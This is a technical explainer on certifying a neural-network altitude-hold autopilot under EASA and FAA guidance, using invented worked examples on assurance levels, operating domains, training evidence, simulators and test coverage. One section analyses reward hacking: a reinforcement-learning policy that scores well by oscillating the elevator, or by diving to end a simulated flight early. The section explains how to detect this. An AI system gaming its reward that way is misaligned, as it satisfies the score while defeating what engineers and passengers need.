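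### One network in three designs

Suppose first that the network has full authority over the elevator. The crew are approaching a runway in cloud, and altitude hold is keeping the aeroplane level at 400 feet while they look for the lights. The network sends a full nose-down command, and the aeroplane falls freely for three seconds until the pilot takes over. By then it has lost 145 feet and is descending at 97 feet per second. If the pilot pulls up at 1.5 g, stopping the descent takes another 290 feet, or 435 feet in total, so the aeroplane hits the ground. (This invented scenario ignores the time the aeroplane takes to respond.) The failure condition is catastrophic, so the network is at level A. Banning altitude hold near the ground would not change this, because full elevator at cruising speed could overload the structure.

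Now suppose an independent limiter between the network and the elevator stops the network from changing the load on the aeroplane by more than 0.2 g. Three seconds after the same failure, the aeroplane has lost 29 feet, and a gentle pull at 1.2 g stops the descent in another 29 feet. The crew have lost a significant part of their safety margin but can recover, so the failure condition is major and the network is level C.

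That result depends on the limiter, which now prevents the catastrophe and therefore needs level A itself. It also needs its own sensors, because if it shares an airspeed reading with the network and that reading freezes, both can go wrong together. The elevator's effect grows with the square of airspeed, so an elevator angle that produces 0.2 g at 150 knots produces about 0.8 g at 300. The limiter does not restrict how long a fault lasts. With a steady 0.2 g error, the aircraft loses 322 feet in ten seconds, so the system also needs an alert that gets the pilot's attention well before then.

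The designer has to put the level A limiter outside the machine-learning constituent, because EASA's initial limit on level A and B items applies to the whole constituent, including its conventional code. Code inside the constituent can also clip the elevator command, but that does not justify assigning the network a lower level.

In the last design, the network only moves a cue on the pilot's display, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. A wrong cue in cruise takes some of the pilot's attention and perhaps reduces comfort, so the failure condition is minor and the network is at level D. The designer would have trouble defending level D for a cue that crews follow at 400 feet in cloud, and would probably restrict the function to cruise. Making the network advisory also moves the system from EASA's Level 2 to Level 1, because the pilot now carries out every action.

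| Design | Worst effect | Failure condition | Network's level | Prospects in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full authority | Impact with the ground or structural failure | Catastrophic | A | Excluded by EASA at first; outside the first ED-324/ARP6983; the FAA wants to start lower |
| Limited authority | About 60 feet of height lost before recovery | Major | C | Possible with EASA after supervised learning; possible through an FAA issue paper |
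| Advice only | Distraction or discomfort | Minor | D | As for limited authority, and DO-178C as it stands |

The routes therefore push designers towards systems that have limited authority or only give advice. The joint standard (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) also restricts them to supervised learning with no adaptation in service. AIN reported that EASA wants its new rules to encourage "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas.

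Adding a limiter moves the most critical job to a simple component that engineers can check completely, but it also prevents the network from making large elevator movements. An altitude hold rarely needs them, but a controller meant to recover a damaged aeroplane would be much less useful without them. Designers of small drones have more freedom, because the FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate there even for systems that could cause a loss of control.

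### Declaring the operating domain

Once the engineers have settled the level, they state the conditions in which the network has to work. EASA asks them to describe the conditions for the whole system in an operational domain (OD), then restate them for the constituent in an operational design domain (ODD), in enough detail to guide the choice of data. The ODD for the altitude hold might look like this, again with invented figures.

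| Parameter | Range | Links to other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 400 feet above the ground to 39,000 feet | None |
| Airspeed | 130 to 330 knots | No more than Mach 0.80, which is the lower limit above about 26,000 feet |
| Weight | 42 to 78 tonnes | None |
| Centre of gravity | 15 to 35% of the way back along the average wing chord | 18 to 33% above 70 tonnes |
| Turbulence | Vertical gusts up to 30 feet per second | Up to 20 feet per second above 300 knots |
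| Sensor faults | One height reading wrong by up to 200 feet, or airspeed frozen for up to two seconds | One fault at a time |

The last column matters because the range of one parameter often depends on another, and EASA expects applicants to record these links. EASA also lets the ODD be narrower than the OD where the network performs badly, or occasionally wider. For example, the developer might train with the centre of gravity as far back as 37% so that the network has examples on both sides of the 35% limit.

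The network receives airspeed and height error, but its inputs omit four of the six parameters: height itself, weight, centre of gravity and gust speed. EASA expects the system to detect when it has left its domain, and considers this relatively simple when there are few inputs. That is true of airspeed, but if someone loads the baggage wrongly and the centre of gravity is too far back, all six inputs can still be in their normal ranges. The system would need a separate estimate of the centre of gravity, and one based on the crew's loading figures would be wrong in this case.

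EASA's objectives give the domain much of the role that tracing requirements to lines of code has in conventional software, although EASA does not call it a substitute for traceability. An engineer follows a requirement to a parameter in the OD, then to the matching parameter in the ODD, to a requirement on the data, to the recorded or simulated flights that meet it, and, through the training records, to the finished weights. If the altitude hold performs badly with a rearward centre of gravity, an investigator can find out whether anyone declared that condition and how many examples of it the network was trained on. The investigator still cannot find the weights responsible, so the chain documents the network's training data but does not explain its behaviour.

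To check that the data cover the domain, EASA suggests dividing each parameter into bands and counting the examples in every combination. With ten bands each for height and airspeed, five each for weight and centre of gravity, four for gusts and three fault states, the altitude hold has 30,000 combinations. Some are impossible, and many of the others will have almost no examples.

Rare conditions can share a cause, so a developer can't leave out a combination just because it would be very unlikely if they were independent. Suppose the centre of gravity is in its rearmost band for 2% of flying time, gusts are in their strongest band for 0.1%, and the airspeed reading is frozen for 0.01%. If these were independent, all three would coincide for about 72 seconds in ten million flight hours. But the storm that produces the gusts can also block the airspeed probes with ice. It might also upset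 a height sensor at the same time, which the table excludes by allowing only one fault. The developer has to simulate these cases, since even a large archive of real flights may contain none.

Counting boxes also cannot reveal a missing parameter. The table omits ice on the tail, which changes how the aeroplane responds to the elevator. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) treats a domain as complete only if no safety-relevant attribute is missing, and proposes a way to look for missing ones. Engineers list attributes under scenery, environment and moving elements, then write statements that include or exclude particular ranges. For a collision-avoidance system, this method produced a more detailed domain than earlier work had. More detail makes omissions easier to spot but cannot show that none remain, so EASA's requirement for specialists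 to review the parameters and their links is still important.

### Turning "hold altitude" into requirements

"Hold altitude" is not yet something a tester can check. It has to become a set of statements about the aeroplane and the controller together, known as the closed loop. The engineers might write these:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Overshoot | After a 200-foot change in selected height, pass the new height by no more than 20 feet |
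| Settling time | After the same change, come within 20 feet in 25 seconds and stay there |
| Turbulence | Stay within 100 feet of the selected height in any gust in the domain |
| Load | Change the load by no more than 0.1 g in calm air; the limiter enforces 0.2 g always |
| Stability margin | Return to the selected height from any error up to 500 feet, even if the elevator is half or twice as effective as expected, or responds 0.25 seconds late |
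| Edge of the domain | Disengage and alert the crew within one second of detecting an exit, and move the elevator by no more than half a degree while doing so |

Each requirement covers every permitted combination of conditions. The one for settling time, for example, is

|h(t) − h*| ≤ 20 feet for all t ≥ 25 seconds and all p in P

where h(t) is the height t seconds after the change, h* is the new selected height, and P is the set of all combinations of speed, weight and so on in the domain, with calm air and working sensors. The words "for all" matter most. A controller that settles in 12 seconds on average but never settles in one corner of the domain fails the requirement, although a test report that gave only the average would make it look excellent.

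The requirement for the edge of the domain needs more thought than the others because EASA distinguishes leaving the network's domain (the ODD) from leaving the system's domain (the OD). If the aeroplane leaves only the ODD, the constituent should keep delivering the intended function, perhaps with a conventional altitude hold. If it also leaves the OD, the function is no longer available, and the system has to alert the crew and stay safe. For this design, the engineers have made the two domains the same at most edges, so that disengaging is the right response to both.

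### Stability margins for a network

Control engineers usually express the stability requirement as a gain margin and a phase margin. The gain margin is the factor by which the controller's response can grow before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured as an angle at the frequency where a signal travels once around the loop without changing in size. Common targets are a gain margin of two and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

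Engineers calculate both margins from the loop's response to small sine waves. In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output, so the margins are the same for large waves as for small ones. A neural network is not linear, so the margins may hold only for the small movements used to measure them.

Suppose the altitude hold responds moderately to each foot of height error up to 100 feet, and three times as strongly to each foot beyond that. In level flight with small disturbances, an engineer measures a gain margin of two, which meets the target. But in a large oscillation, the stronger response applies for much of each cycle. By a standard approximation, the average response exceeds twice its original value once the oscillation reaches about 250 feet either side of the selected height. The oscillation then grows until the limiter or the elevator's stops contain it. A 200-foot change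 in selected height might never trigger this growth, so the stability requirement covers initial errors of up to 500 feet.

While the same hidden units stay on, the example network's output is a linear function of its inputs plus a constant, so an engineer can calculate ordinary stability margins for that region of the inputs. But the 64 units of the first layer can divide the six-dimensional input space into up to about 83 million regions, and the second layer can divide each of those into as many again. Even good margins in every region would not prove the loop stable, because switching between two regions can destabilize a loop that is stable in each.

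The requirement above therefore defines the margins by what the aeroplane does. A tester multiplies the elevator's effectiveness by a factor between 0.5 and 2, or delays the command, and checks whether the height error still dies away. A phase margin of 45 degrees corresponds to 0.26 seconds of delay in a linear loop that crosses over at 3 radians per second, so the 0.25-second requirement (five of the controller's 50-millisecond cycles) is about as strict as the classical phase-margin requirement. Local margins are still worth calculating because a poor one quickly warns of trouble.

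The word "stability" can mislead because it has two meanings here. EASA's requirements for the trained model include stability measures, tested with perturbations that are representative of the domain. These concern how much the model's output changes when its input changes. To a control engineer, stability means that a disturbance to the aeroplane dies away over time. A network could easily pass EASA's test and still fly the aeroplane into a slow oscillation.

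### The FAA's six characteristics

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model that determine how reliably it can do its job. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency expects applicants to write requirements for each one and then show that the deployed system meets them. For an altitude hold trained to copy an existing autopilot, the requirements might be:

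| Characteristic | What it measures | Example requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Match the autopilot's elevator command to within 0.3 degrees on every example |
| Behaviour | Output inside the domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Meet the closed-loop requirements inside; never command an elevator rate above 5 degrees per second outside |
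| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | Average error of no more than 0.1 degrees on new flights |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 99% confidence that no more than one command in 10,000 is wrong by over 0.5 degrees |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes slightly | No more than twice the response to height error found in level flight |
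| Data completeness | Coverage of the valid inputs by modelling data | At least 100 examples in every possible box of the domain |

Precision can be measured only if the data contain a correct answer for each input. Reinforcement learning does not provide those answers, so the developer would have to propose another reference or argue that the closed-loop requirements replace the precision requirement.

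The sensitivity requirement would have ruled out the network whose response tripled beyond 100 feet. But it does not establish stability on its own, because a weak response can also cause an oscillation if it arrives late. Of the six, only behaviour clearly allows for requirements on a whole flight, because the others cover only the network's calculation and not the aeroplane's motion.

Expected error is the easiest of the six to misuse. The altitude hold issues 72,000 commands in an hour. If 360 of them are wrong by 20 degrees and the rest are perfect, the average error is 0.1 degrees and the network meets the requirement, even if those 360 commands are consecutive and amount to an 18-second hard-over.

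EASA runs into the same problem when it connects learning assurance to the safety assessment. Conventional practice assigns no failure rate to software, but EASA suggests that applicants estimate how often a model will fail from its measured errors, with a margin for unfamiliar inputs. It cautions that these errors are "quantities on average", and accepts that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis needs further research. An average over inputs is not a failure rate per flight hour unless the inputs appear in the test as often as they do in service, and it gives little information about whether errors occur in succession. EASA also tells applicants to find the parts of the domain where errors are high and deal with them separately. For the altitude hold, the engineers should add a limit on the size and duration of the worst errors, such as no error above 0.5 degrees for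 more than half a second.

### Specifying properties without specifying the function

With this many requirements, someone may object that engineers who can write down exactly what the altitude hold should do can program it without training a network, and that without such a description they have nothing to certify a network against.

But the requirements describe properties of a good controller without specifying which elevator command to send for given inputs. Many controllers could satisfy them, and checking whether a controller does is a different task from finding one that does. Pham (2025), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, takes a similar position for the FAA. A component's requirements come from the system around it and do not depend on how the developer builds it. The settling-time requirement, for example, would be the same for a conventional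 altitude hold. Pham argues that verifying the requirements should not depend on how the component is built either.

The objection is stronger where nobody can write the properties down. No engineer can define a runway in pixels, for example, and NASA (2023) has asked whether developers could extract a usable specification from a dataset instead. Flight control requirements are easier to write, because engineers have been specifying overshoot and stability for decades.

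Engineers already build conventional controllers that meet these requirements, so there may be no good reason to train one for an ordinary altitude hold. Training makes more sense when the best known method is too slow to run on board, and the FAA lists fast approximations of difficult equations among the uses it expects to consider.

A list of properties also leaves gaps. An altitude hold could meet every requirement in the table while continually moving the elevator slightly back and forth, wearing out its actuators. An engineer designing a conventional controller would avoid this without being told. Training may produce this behaviour unless the score penalises it, so someone has to notice the gap and write another requirement.

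The FAA and NASA have been exploring a way of organising such arguments called the "overarching properties", which C. Michael Holloway of NASA has set out. It replaces a long list of prescribed activities with three things for the applicant to show:

- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely capture what people want from the system. For the altitude hold, this covers the choice of domain and the numbers in the requirements.
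- **Correctness:** the system does what those requirements say under the conditions it will meet. Tests and proofs of the closed loop belong here.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The FAA considers the approach promising where conventional methods do not fit, and names innocuity as the largest challenge for AI. A reviewer cannot pick out untraced code in the altitude hold and judge whether it is harmless, because the same 4,673 numbers produce both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour. The applicant has to argue from the outputs instead, and the limiter makes this much easier. Any unintended behaviour the network has learned can change the load by at most 0.2 g, so the applicant can concentrate on what harm a command of that size could do if it lasted.

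## Training the controller and moving it onto the aircraft

Training has to produce a network that makes the aeroplane behave as the altitude hold requirements specify. An inspector cannot tell from the 4,673 trained weights which simulator the developer used, how many training runs failed, or whether anybody looked at the test results before choosing the network. EASA therefore wants the developer to plan the whole process in advance and keep evidence from every step.

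### What each step leaves behind

The objectives in this table come from EASA's Issue 2 guidance. Some are given as summarised in EASA's (2024) slides on a research project. The evidence listed is what the altitude hold's developer might keep.

| Step | Evidence | Main objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A plan for all the later steps, stating how the developer will meet each objective | DA-01 |
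| Simulator or flight data | Origin, accuracy and resolution of the data; comparisons of the simulator with the aeroplane | DA-04, DM-01 |
| Sampling the domain | Number of examples in each combination of height, speed, weight and so on, with reasons for any gaps | DM-01, DM-07, DM-08 |
| Labels or reward | Version of the autopilot that supplied the commands, or the reward formula and the reason for each term | DM-02-SL for labels |
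| Training runs | Software versions, settings, random seeds and learning curves, including those of failed runs | LM-07, LM-11 |
| Model selection | The candidates, their validation scores and the rule for choosing among them | LM-07 |
| Independent test | Results on flights that played no part in training or selection | LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-14 |
| Freezing | The weights file, its checksum and a link to the run that produced it | Configuration control |

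A developer can easily spoil the independent test by accident. The altitude hold receives new readings every 50 milliseconds, and consecutive readings are nearly identical. If the developer shuffles all the readings and sets a fifth aside for testing, almost every test example will be nearly identical to one in the training set, so a network that has memorised its data will pass. The developer has to set aside whole flights instead. EASA expects strict independence for more critical functions and may accept some shared data for less critical ones, but overlap this close would make the test worthless at any level of criticality.

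Cleaning the data can also do harm. EASA's suggestions include filling a missing value with the dataset's average and sometimes removing outliers. In a flight recording, an average inserted between two readings can look like a sudden jump in height, and the outliers may be the strong gusts that the network most needs to learn from.

LM-11 concerns whether the training algorithm is stable, meaning that a small change in the training produces a similar network. The slides rate this as easy to test but possibly hard to achieve. In one experiment, researchers retrained a network that finds dents in aircraft after removing part of its training data. For one class of dent, accuracy held up until three-quarters of the data had been removed. A similar test for a controller trained by reinforcement learning is to repeat the training with different random seeds. If two runs in ten produce a network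 that oscillates, the developer can still choose a good one from the other runs, but the training process is not reliable.

Training also creates new requirements. Suppose the developer finds that the network behaves better with a filter on the vertical-speed reading. The filter becomes a requirement, but it adds a delay, which reduces the stability margin. EASA calls such additions "derived requirements" and expects the developer to send them back to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment.

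### A reward that favours the wrong controller

Suppose the developer trains the altitude hold by reinforcement learning and scores each 50-millisecond step with the reward introduced earlier,

r = −e² − λd²

with the height error e in feet and the elevator change d in degrees. As before, λ is the price of moving the elevator. (The figures that follow are invented.)

If λ is zero, the network does best by reacting as hard as it can to every small change in vertical speed, including noise in the sensor. In gusty air it keeps the typical height error to 3 feet, but it swings the elevator between one degree up and one degree down at every step. A smoother network lets the error reach 5 feet and moves the elevator by about a tenth of a degree per step. Their average scores per step are:

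| λ | Oscillating network | Smooth network | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | −25 | Oscillating |
| 1 | −13 | −25.01 | Oscillating |
| 10 | −49 | −25.1 | Smooth |

The oscillation hardly affects the height. If each swing changes the load by 0.1 g for 50 milliseconds, the aeroplane moves up and down by about a thousandth of a foot. The oscillating network therefore scores better than the smooth one unless λ is above about 4. That includes λ = 1, which penalises one degree of elevator movement as much as one foot of height error. If λ is far too large, the best-scoring network hardly moves the elevator and lets the height drift.

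The rule for ending a simulated flight can cause worse behaviour. Suppose a flight starts 500 feet above the ground with a selected height of 1,000 feet. If the aeroplane drops below 400 feet, it leaves its operating domain, and the simulator stops the flight and adds a penalty of one million points. Climbing at a steady 20 feet per second takes 25 seconds and adds up to about 42 million points in squared height error. Diving as hard as the 0.2 g limiter allows ends the flight in 5.6 seconds, with a total of about 33 million points including the penalty. Training would therefore favour the dive. The penalty equals only four time steps at the starting error. The developer could raise it above 10 million, or add points for the time the flight had left.

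In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) use "reward hacking", the usual term, for cases where the highest-scoring policy behaves in ways nobody wants. (A policy is the rule a controller uses to choose its actions, which here is the network itself.) They advise developers to use the reward to track training progress and other measures to judge safety. For the altitude hold, someone should count elevator reversals and plot whole flights, because the total score would be excellent in both examples.

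### When the simulator replaces the dataset

EASA built learning assurance around separate datasets for training, validation and testing. An inspector can count the examples a fixed dataset has in each part of the domain and check the labels. Reinforcement learning has no such dataset at the start. The network's own commands determine which heights, speeds and pitch angles it encounters next, so the data change as the network learns. Early in training, the altitude hold ranges widely over the domain. Later it spends nearly all its time close to the selected height and may get worse at recovering from large errors. Two runs with different seeds also produce different data.

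The developer can save a log of every condition visited and count the examples in it only after training. Before training, the developer can control the simulator, the starting conditions and the reward. Imrie and colleagues therefore apply the usual tests of data quality to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and produce sensor readings that resemble those of the deployed system. The training plan has to make the network explore and return to important conditions.

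A simulator used for training cannot easily provide an independent test. A developer can quickly generate many new test flights, but if the simulator has the wrong aerodynamics, those flights have the same error as the training flights. The network could pass all of them and still fail on the aircraft. An independent test therefore needs data from outside the training setup, such as recorded flights or flights from a simulator that another team built.

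Controllers that learn from examples have a milder version of the problem. A good autopilot rarely strays far from the selected height, so recordings of it contain few large height errors. A network that copies the autopilot imperfectly will let the aircraft drift into conditions that the recordings barely cover, where the network's commands get worse and the aircraft drifts further. The developer can reduce this problem by starting simulated flights far from the selected height and recording how the autopilot recovers.

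Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, propose that applicants show how closely the simulated environment and vehicle match the real ones, and that they check sequences of actions as well as single actions. Checking sequences would catch the oscillating elevator, which a check of single actions would miss because each command is within limits.

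### AMLAS-RL

Imrie and colleagues, at the University of York, offer the most detailed process of this kind, AMLAS-RL. It adapts an earlier method for building safety arguments about supervised learning and has six stages:

1. Set the safety requirements for the learned component from those of the system.
2. Translate them into terms the training team can use. A controller with full control of the vehicle may need little translation.
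3. Write plans for training, internal testing and verification. These replace the datasets of the original method.
4. Design the reward, train candidates and choose one using the internal test plan.
5. Have a separate team verify it, following a plan that the developers have not seen.
6. Test it in the complete system and log the sequences of events that lead to failures.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Keeping the verification plan secret from the developers restores some of the independence lost by using a simulator, because they cannot tune the network to tests they don't know about.

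The process was demonstrated on a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, running out of energy or spending long in unsafe zones. The network took 48 range readings as input and set the speeds of two wheels.

| Measure | Limit | Developers' test, 1,000 trials | Verification, 500 random trials | Verification, 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
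| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 20 steps | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three limits in random trials but missed two of them when it started near the obstacle, so the verification team recommended returning to stage 3. The targeted tests were useful, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With 250 trials, a drop to 57.6% could easily be chance. The time limit applies to each mission, and many missions could have taken more than 20 steps even though the average was 16, so the vehicle may have been failing in the random trials too.

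The printed reward formula also mistakenly subtracts penalties that are already negative, so hitting the obstacle would add 10 points. In the formulas for the mathematical check of the vehicle's behaviour, the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle" are swapped. The results suggest that the software had both right, but an independent reviewer of an aircraft's reward and requirements should look for such errors.

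### What MLEAP found

EASA's *MLEAP* research project, which was meant to find practical ways to demonstrate generalisation bounds, also studied data completeness. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis worked on it for two years. It covered models trained offline with supervised learning.

A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the operating domain, and representative if its main characteristics are distributed as they will be in service. These goals conflict. If strong gusts occupy 0.1% of flying time, they make up only 0.1% of a representative dataset for the altitude hold, which may be too few examples to learn from. Adding more strong-gust examples makes the dataset more complete but less representative.

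The researchers found more than 80 methods for assessing these properties and selected about 20 for testing. None isolated any of the factors that influence completeness and representativeness, so experts still had to interpret the results. Another part of the project showed the effects of narrow data. An Airbus speech recogniser did very well on Airbus's own recordings, which came from a few French airports, but poorly on recordings from elsewhere.

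The project had clearer results on generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can perform on new inputs than on the data used to assess it. One of the simplest bounds shows why size matters. With confidence 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where b is the number of bits needed to store the weights and n is the number of independent training examples. The altitude hold has 4,673 weights and biases of 32 bits each, so b is 149,536. To bring the last term down to one percentage point, the developer needs about 518 million examples. That is a lot, but a simulator could produce them. A vision network with 100 million parameters and the same number of examples would get a bound of 146 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

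MLEAP's researchers tried more than a dozen bounds. Some were tight for small networks with plenty of data but inconclusive for deep networks. This helps flight control, where networks can be small. But a bound assumes that the examples are independent and come from the conditions the network will meet in service. Successive readings from one flight are not independent, and a simulator with wrong aerodynamics does not reproduce those conditions.

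Neural networks can miss their target even on a small, well-defined task. One study examined 45 networks meant to reproduce the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The tables cover about 600 million possible inputs, and the target was 100% agreement with them. The networks performed well but did not reach it, and two attempts to correct for the overrepresented "clear of conflict" answer did not clearly improve generalisation.

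### The gap between simulator and aeroplane

The oscillating altitude hold might score well only because its simulator moves the elevator instantly. A real actuator takes time to respond, so it would lag behind commands that reverse every 50 milliseconds, and the network would lose much of the benefit of oscillating. Training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score, including behaviour that depends on the simulator's errors.

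A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which the developer changes the simulator's properties from one flight to the next. The altitude hold might train with an elevator between half and twice as effective as expected and a delay of up to 0.25 seconds, matching its stability requirement. Training then looks for weights w that maximise

J(w) = average of R(w, p) over all the simulators p

where R is the total reward for a flight. The network can no longer rely on one exact response, but it may become more cautious than the real aeroplane requires.

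A controller can perform well on average and still fail in a rare, dangerous combination of conditions. Suppose the developer varies five properties independently. The chance that all five are in their worst tenth is one in 100,000, so a million training flights contain about ten such cases, and failing all ten barely affects the average. The developer should sample these combinations more often and test them separately. Randomisation also cannot add an effect that no version of the simulator models, such as ice on the tail.

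Engineers can measure part of the gap before the network flies. A pilot moves the elevator in a set pattern, and engineers put the same movements into the simulator and compare its pitch rate and height with the aeroplane's. If the aeroplane pitches 15% faster than predicted, the training range already covers the difference. If its fuselage bends in a way that the simulator omits, engineers have to improve the simulator.

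Imrie and colleagues avoid this problem in their AMLAS-RL demonstration by assuming that the simulator captures the vehicle perfectly, and they plan to repeat the task with a physical robot. In air transport, according to Ribeiro and colleagues, the lack of a legal framework for deploying these methods makes it harder to study how simulation differs from real operation. Such studies would provide some of the evidence a regulator would need to create that framework.

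### From training computer to avionics

Developers usually train a network on powerful graphics processors and run it on different hardware in flight. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, examines what can change in the move. The developer exports the network's structure and weights to a neutral file format, then turns them into code for the aircraft. The training software and the flight software may handle an operation or its default settings differently. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

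The altitude hold avoids much of the difficulty because it is small. Each command takes 4,544 multiplications, or about 91,000 a second, and the parameters fill 19 kilobytes. Cima and colleagues estimate that a camera-based object detector may need about ten trillion operations a second. Such a detector would probably require a graphics processor, whose makers keep many details secret, or a custom chip. Ordinary processors should be enough for the altitude hold, and some already come with certification evidence.

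Larger networks often need reduced numerical precision, known as quantisation. With n bits, the available values are a distance s apart, where

s = (highest value − lowest value) / (2ⁿ − 1)

If an 8-bit input represents height errors from −500 to +500 feet, s is 3.9 feet. Errors smaller than about 2 feet then round to zero, so the aeroplane may hunt slowly up and down around the selected height. With 16 bits, s is 0.015 feet and the problem practically disappears. Developers can also shrink a network by pruning, which removes weights that contribute little, but they usually have to train it further afterwards, so earlier test results may no longer apply. The altitude hold does not need either method.

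Timing is also easier to predict for this network because it does the same arithmetic for every input. Its longest running time should therefore be close to its average. The developer still has to add up the age of the sensor readings, the calculation time and the actuator's delay, and train the network with a realistic total delay. The code that scales the inputs matters just as much. If training used metres and the aircraft supplies feet, the aircraft will fly badly even with a perfect copy of the weights.

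Cima and colleagues set out conditions of different strength for saying that the flown network f′ matches the trained network f:

- f′(x) = f(x) for every input x. All the properties of the trained network carry over.
- |f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x. Properties carry over if they have enough margin to absorb an error of ε.
- The difference is below ε on average. This allows large errors on rare inputs.

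The average condition is too weak for a controller, because the rare errors could come one after another. The middle condition is more realistic, but even a tiny error changes the aeroplane's motion and therefore the next input. The developer should therefore compare individual outputs on both computers, then repeat whole simulated flights with the flight computer in the loop. A useful extra check is to convert the exported network back to its original format and compare it with the original network. For a network this small, the developer could also run every acceptance test on the flight code itself, and would then rely much less on a match with the training computer.

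### Evidence about the process or the network

The FAA objects that the draft joint standard relies too much on process and too little on the finished network. This objection is consistent with the agency's other positions, since five of the six characteristics it wants applicants to specify concern the model's output. Pham similarly argues that verification should not depend on how a component was built.

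A developer can follow every step of the training process, keep perfect records and still get a network that oscillates, and repeating the process may produce a different one. The training software is also far larger than anything aviation would certify. In April 2021, Cima and colleagues counted more than 9,500 C++ files and 3,000 Python files in TensorFlow, a popular training framework. They think the framework doesn't need to be highly reliable as long as someone detects its errors, which means examining the network it produces.

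EASA holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. This goes too far for a frozen network, because the altitude hold's commands depend only on its weights and inputs. The claim is much more convincing when applied to the evidence about a network. A test score means little if the developer trained on the test flights, or tried a thousand networks on them and submitted the best, and nobody could detect either from the weights. The generalisation bounds depend on similar facts about the data. Even the FAA's list includes data completeness, which nobody can measure from the network alone.

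The case for certifying the altitude hold should depend mostly on evidence about the finished network, because the network is small and engineers can fly it through millions of simulated flights. Process records are still needed to show that those flights resemble real ones and that the developer did not use them to choose the network. The case for a vision network with 100 million parameters would have to depend more on its training records, because its bounds are uninformative and its possible inputs are far harder to cover.

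## Deciding how much testing is enough

Engineers can fly the finished altitude hold through millions of simulated flights, so somebody has to decide when to stop. For conventional software, DO-178C requires the developer to test every requirement and, from level C upwards, to exercise the code's structure to a set degree with those tests. A trained network meets the structural requirement almost immediately, even if it has faults, so its developer needs another way to decide when testing is enough.

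### What structural coverage is for

Structural coverage helps developers find code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer, for convenience during development, adds a branch that re-engages altitude hold ten seconds after it disengages, and forgets to remove it. Every test might pass, but a coverage tool records which lines ran during the tests and would list this branch as never executed. The developer then has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the branch should not exist. Writing a test just to run the branch would raise the coverage figure without resolving which of these is true.

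DO-178C uses three measures of coverage, which these lines illustrate:

```
alert = false
if heights_disagree and engaged:
    alert = true
```

Statement coverage means the tests have executed every line. Here, one test with the heights disagreeing and altitude hold engaged is enough. Decision coverage also requires each decision to come out both true and false, so the tester might add a case where the heights agree and altitude hold is off.

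Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) exposes that mistake because it requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The tester needs three cases: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

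Level D requires none of these measures. Level C requires statement coverage, level B adds decision coverage, and level A adds MC/DC.

### One run covers the network

The code for the altitude hold's hidden units can be a single loop with one decision, which sets a unit's total to zero if it is negative. To calculate one elevator command, the program goes through the loop 128 times, once per hidden unit, and executes every line. The total will almost certainly be negative for some units and positive for others, so the decision comes out both ways. Because the decision has only one condition, the same run also achieves MC/DC. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can give 100% structural coverage of a neural network.

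In theory, 128 units in two layers have 2¹²⁸ on/off patterns, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. With only six inputs, the network can produce at most about 7 × 10¹⁵ of them. Testing that many at a million patterns a second would take about 220 years.

The coverage figure also depends on how the code is written. If a code generator writes out 128 separate blocks, one for each unit, instead of a loop, decision coverage requires tests that switch every unit both on and off. The controller then needs more tests even though it flies identically.

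Losing structural coverage as a measure of testing matters most at levels A and B, which EASA's current guidance and the first version of the joint standard exclude anyway. At level C, only statement coverage loses its value, and level D, where Collins put its cruise-level adviser, requires no structural coverage. Coverage still works for the conventional code around the network. The limiter, for example, is a level A item, so its developer has to achieve MC/DC.

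### Neuron coverage

Researchers have tried measuring coverage of the network's units instead of its code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Neuron coverage is harder to achieve than code coverage. In three networks that read handwritten digits, a full set of 10,000 test images activated only 58%, 76% and 84% of the units.

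*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reviews stricter versions. One divides each unit's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, a form of MC/DC for networks, treats a unit in one layer as a condition and a unit in the next as a decision. The altitude hold has 4,096 such pairs between its hidden layers.

Developers can use these measures to decide when to stop testing only if tests with higher coverage find more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, two of which steer a car from camera images. They used two standard algorithms that alter an image slightly until the network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewards activating more units. Of 64 results, only two showed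 a strong positive correlation between coverage and successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic.

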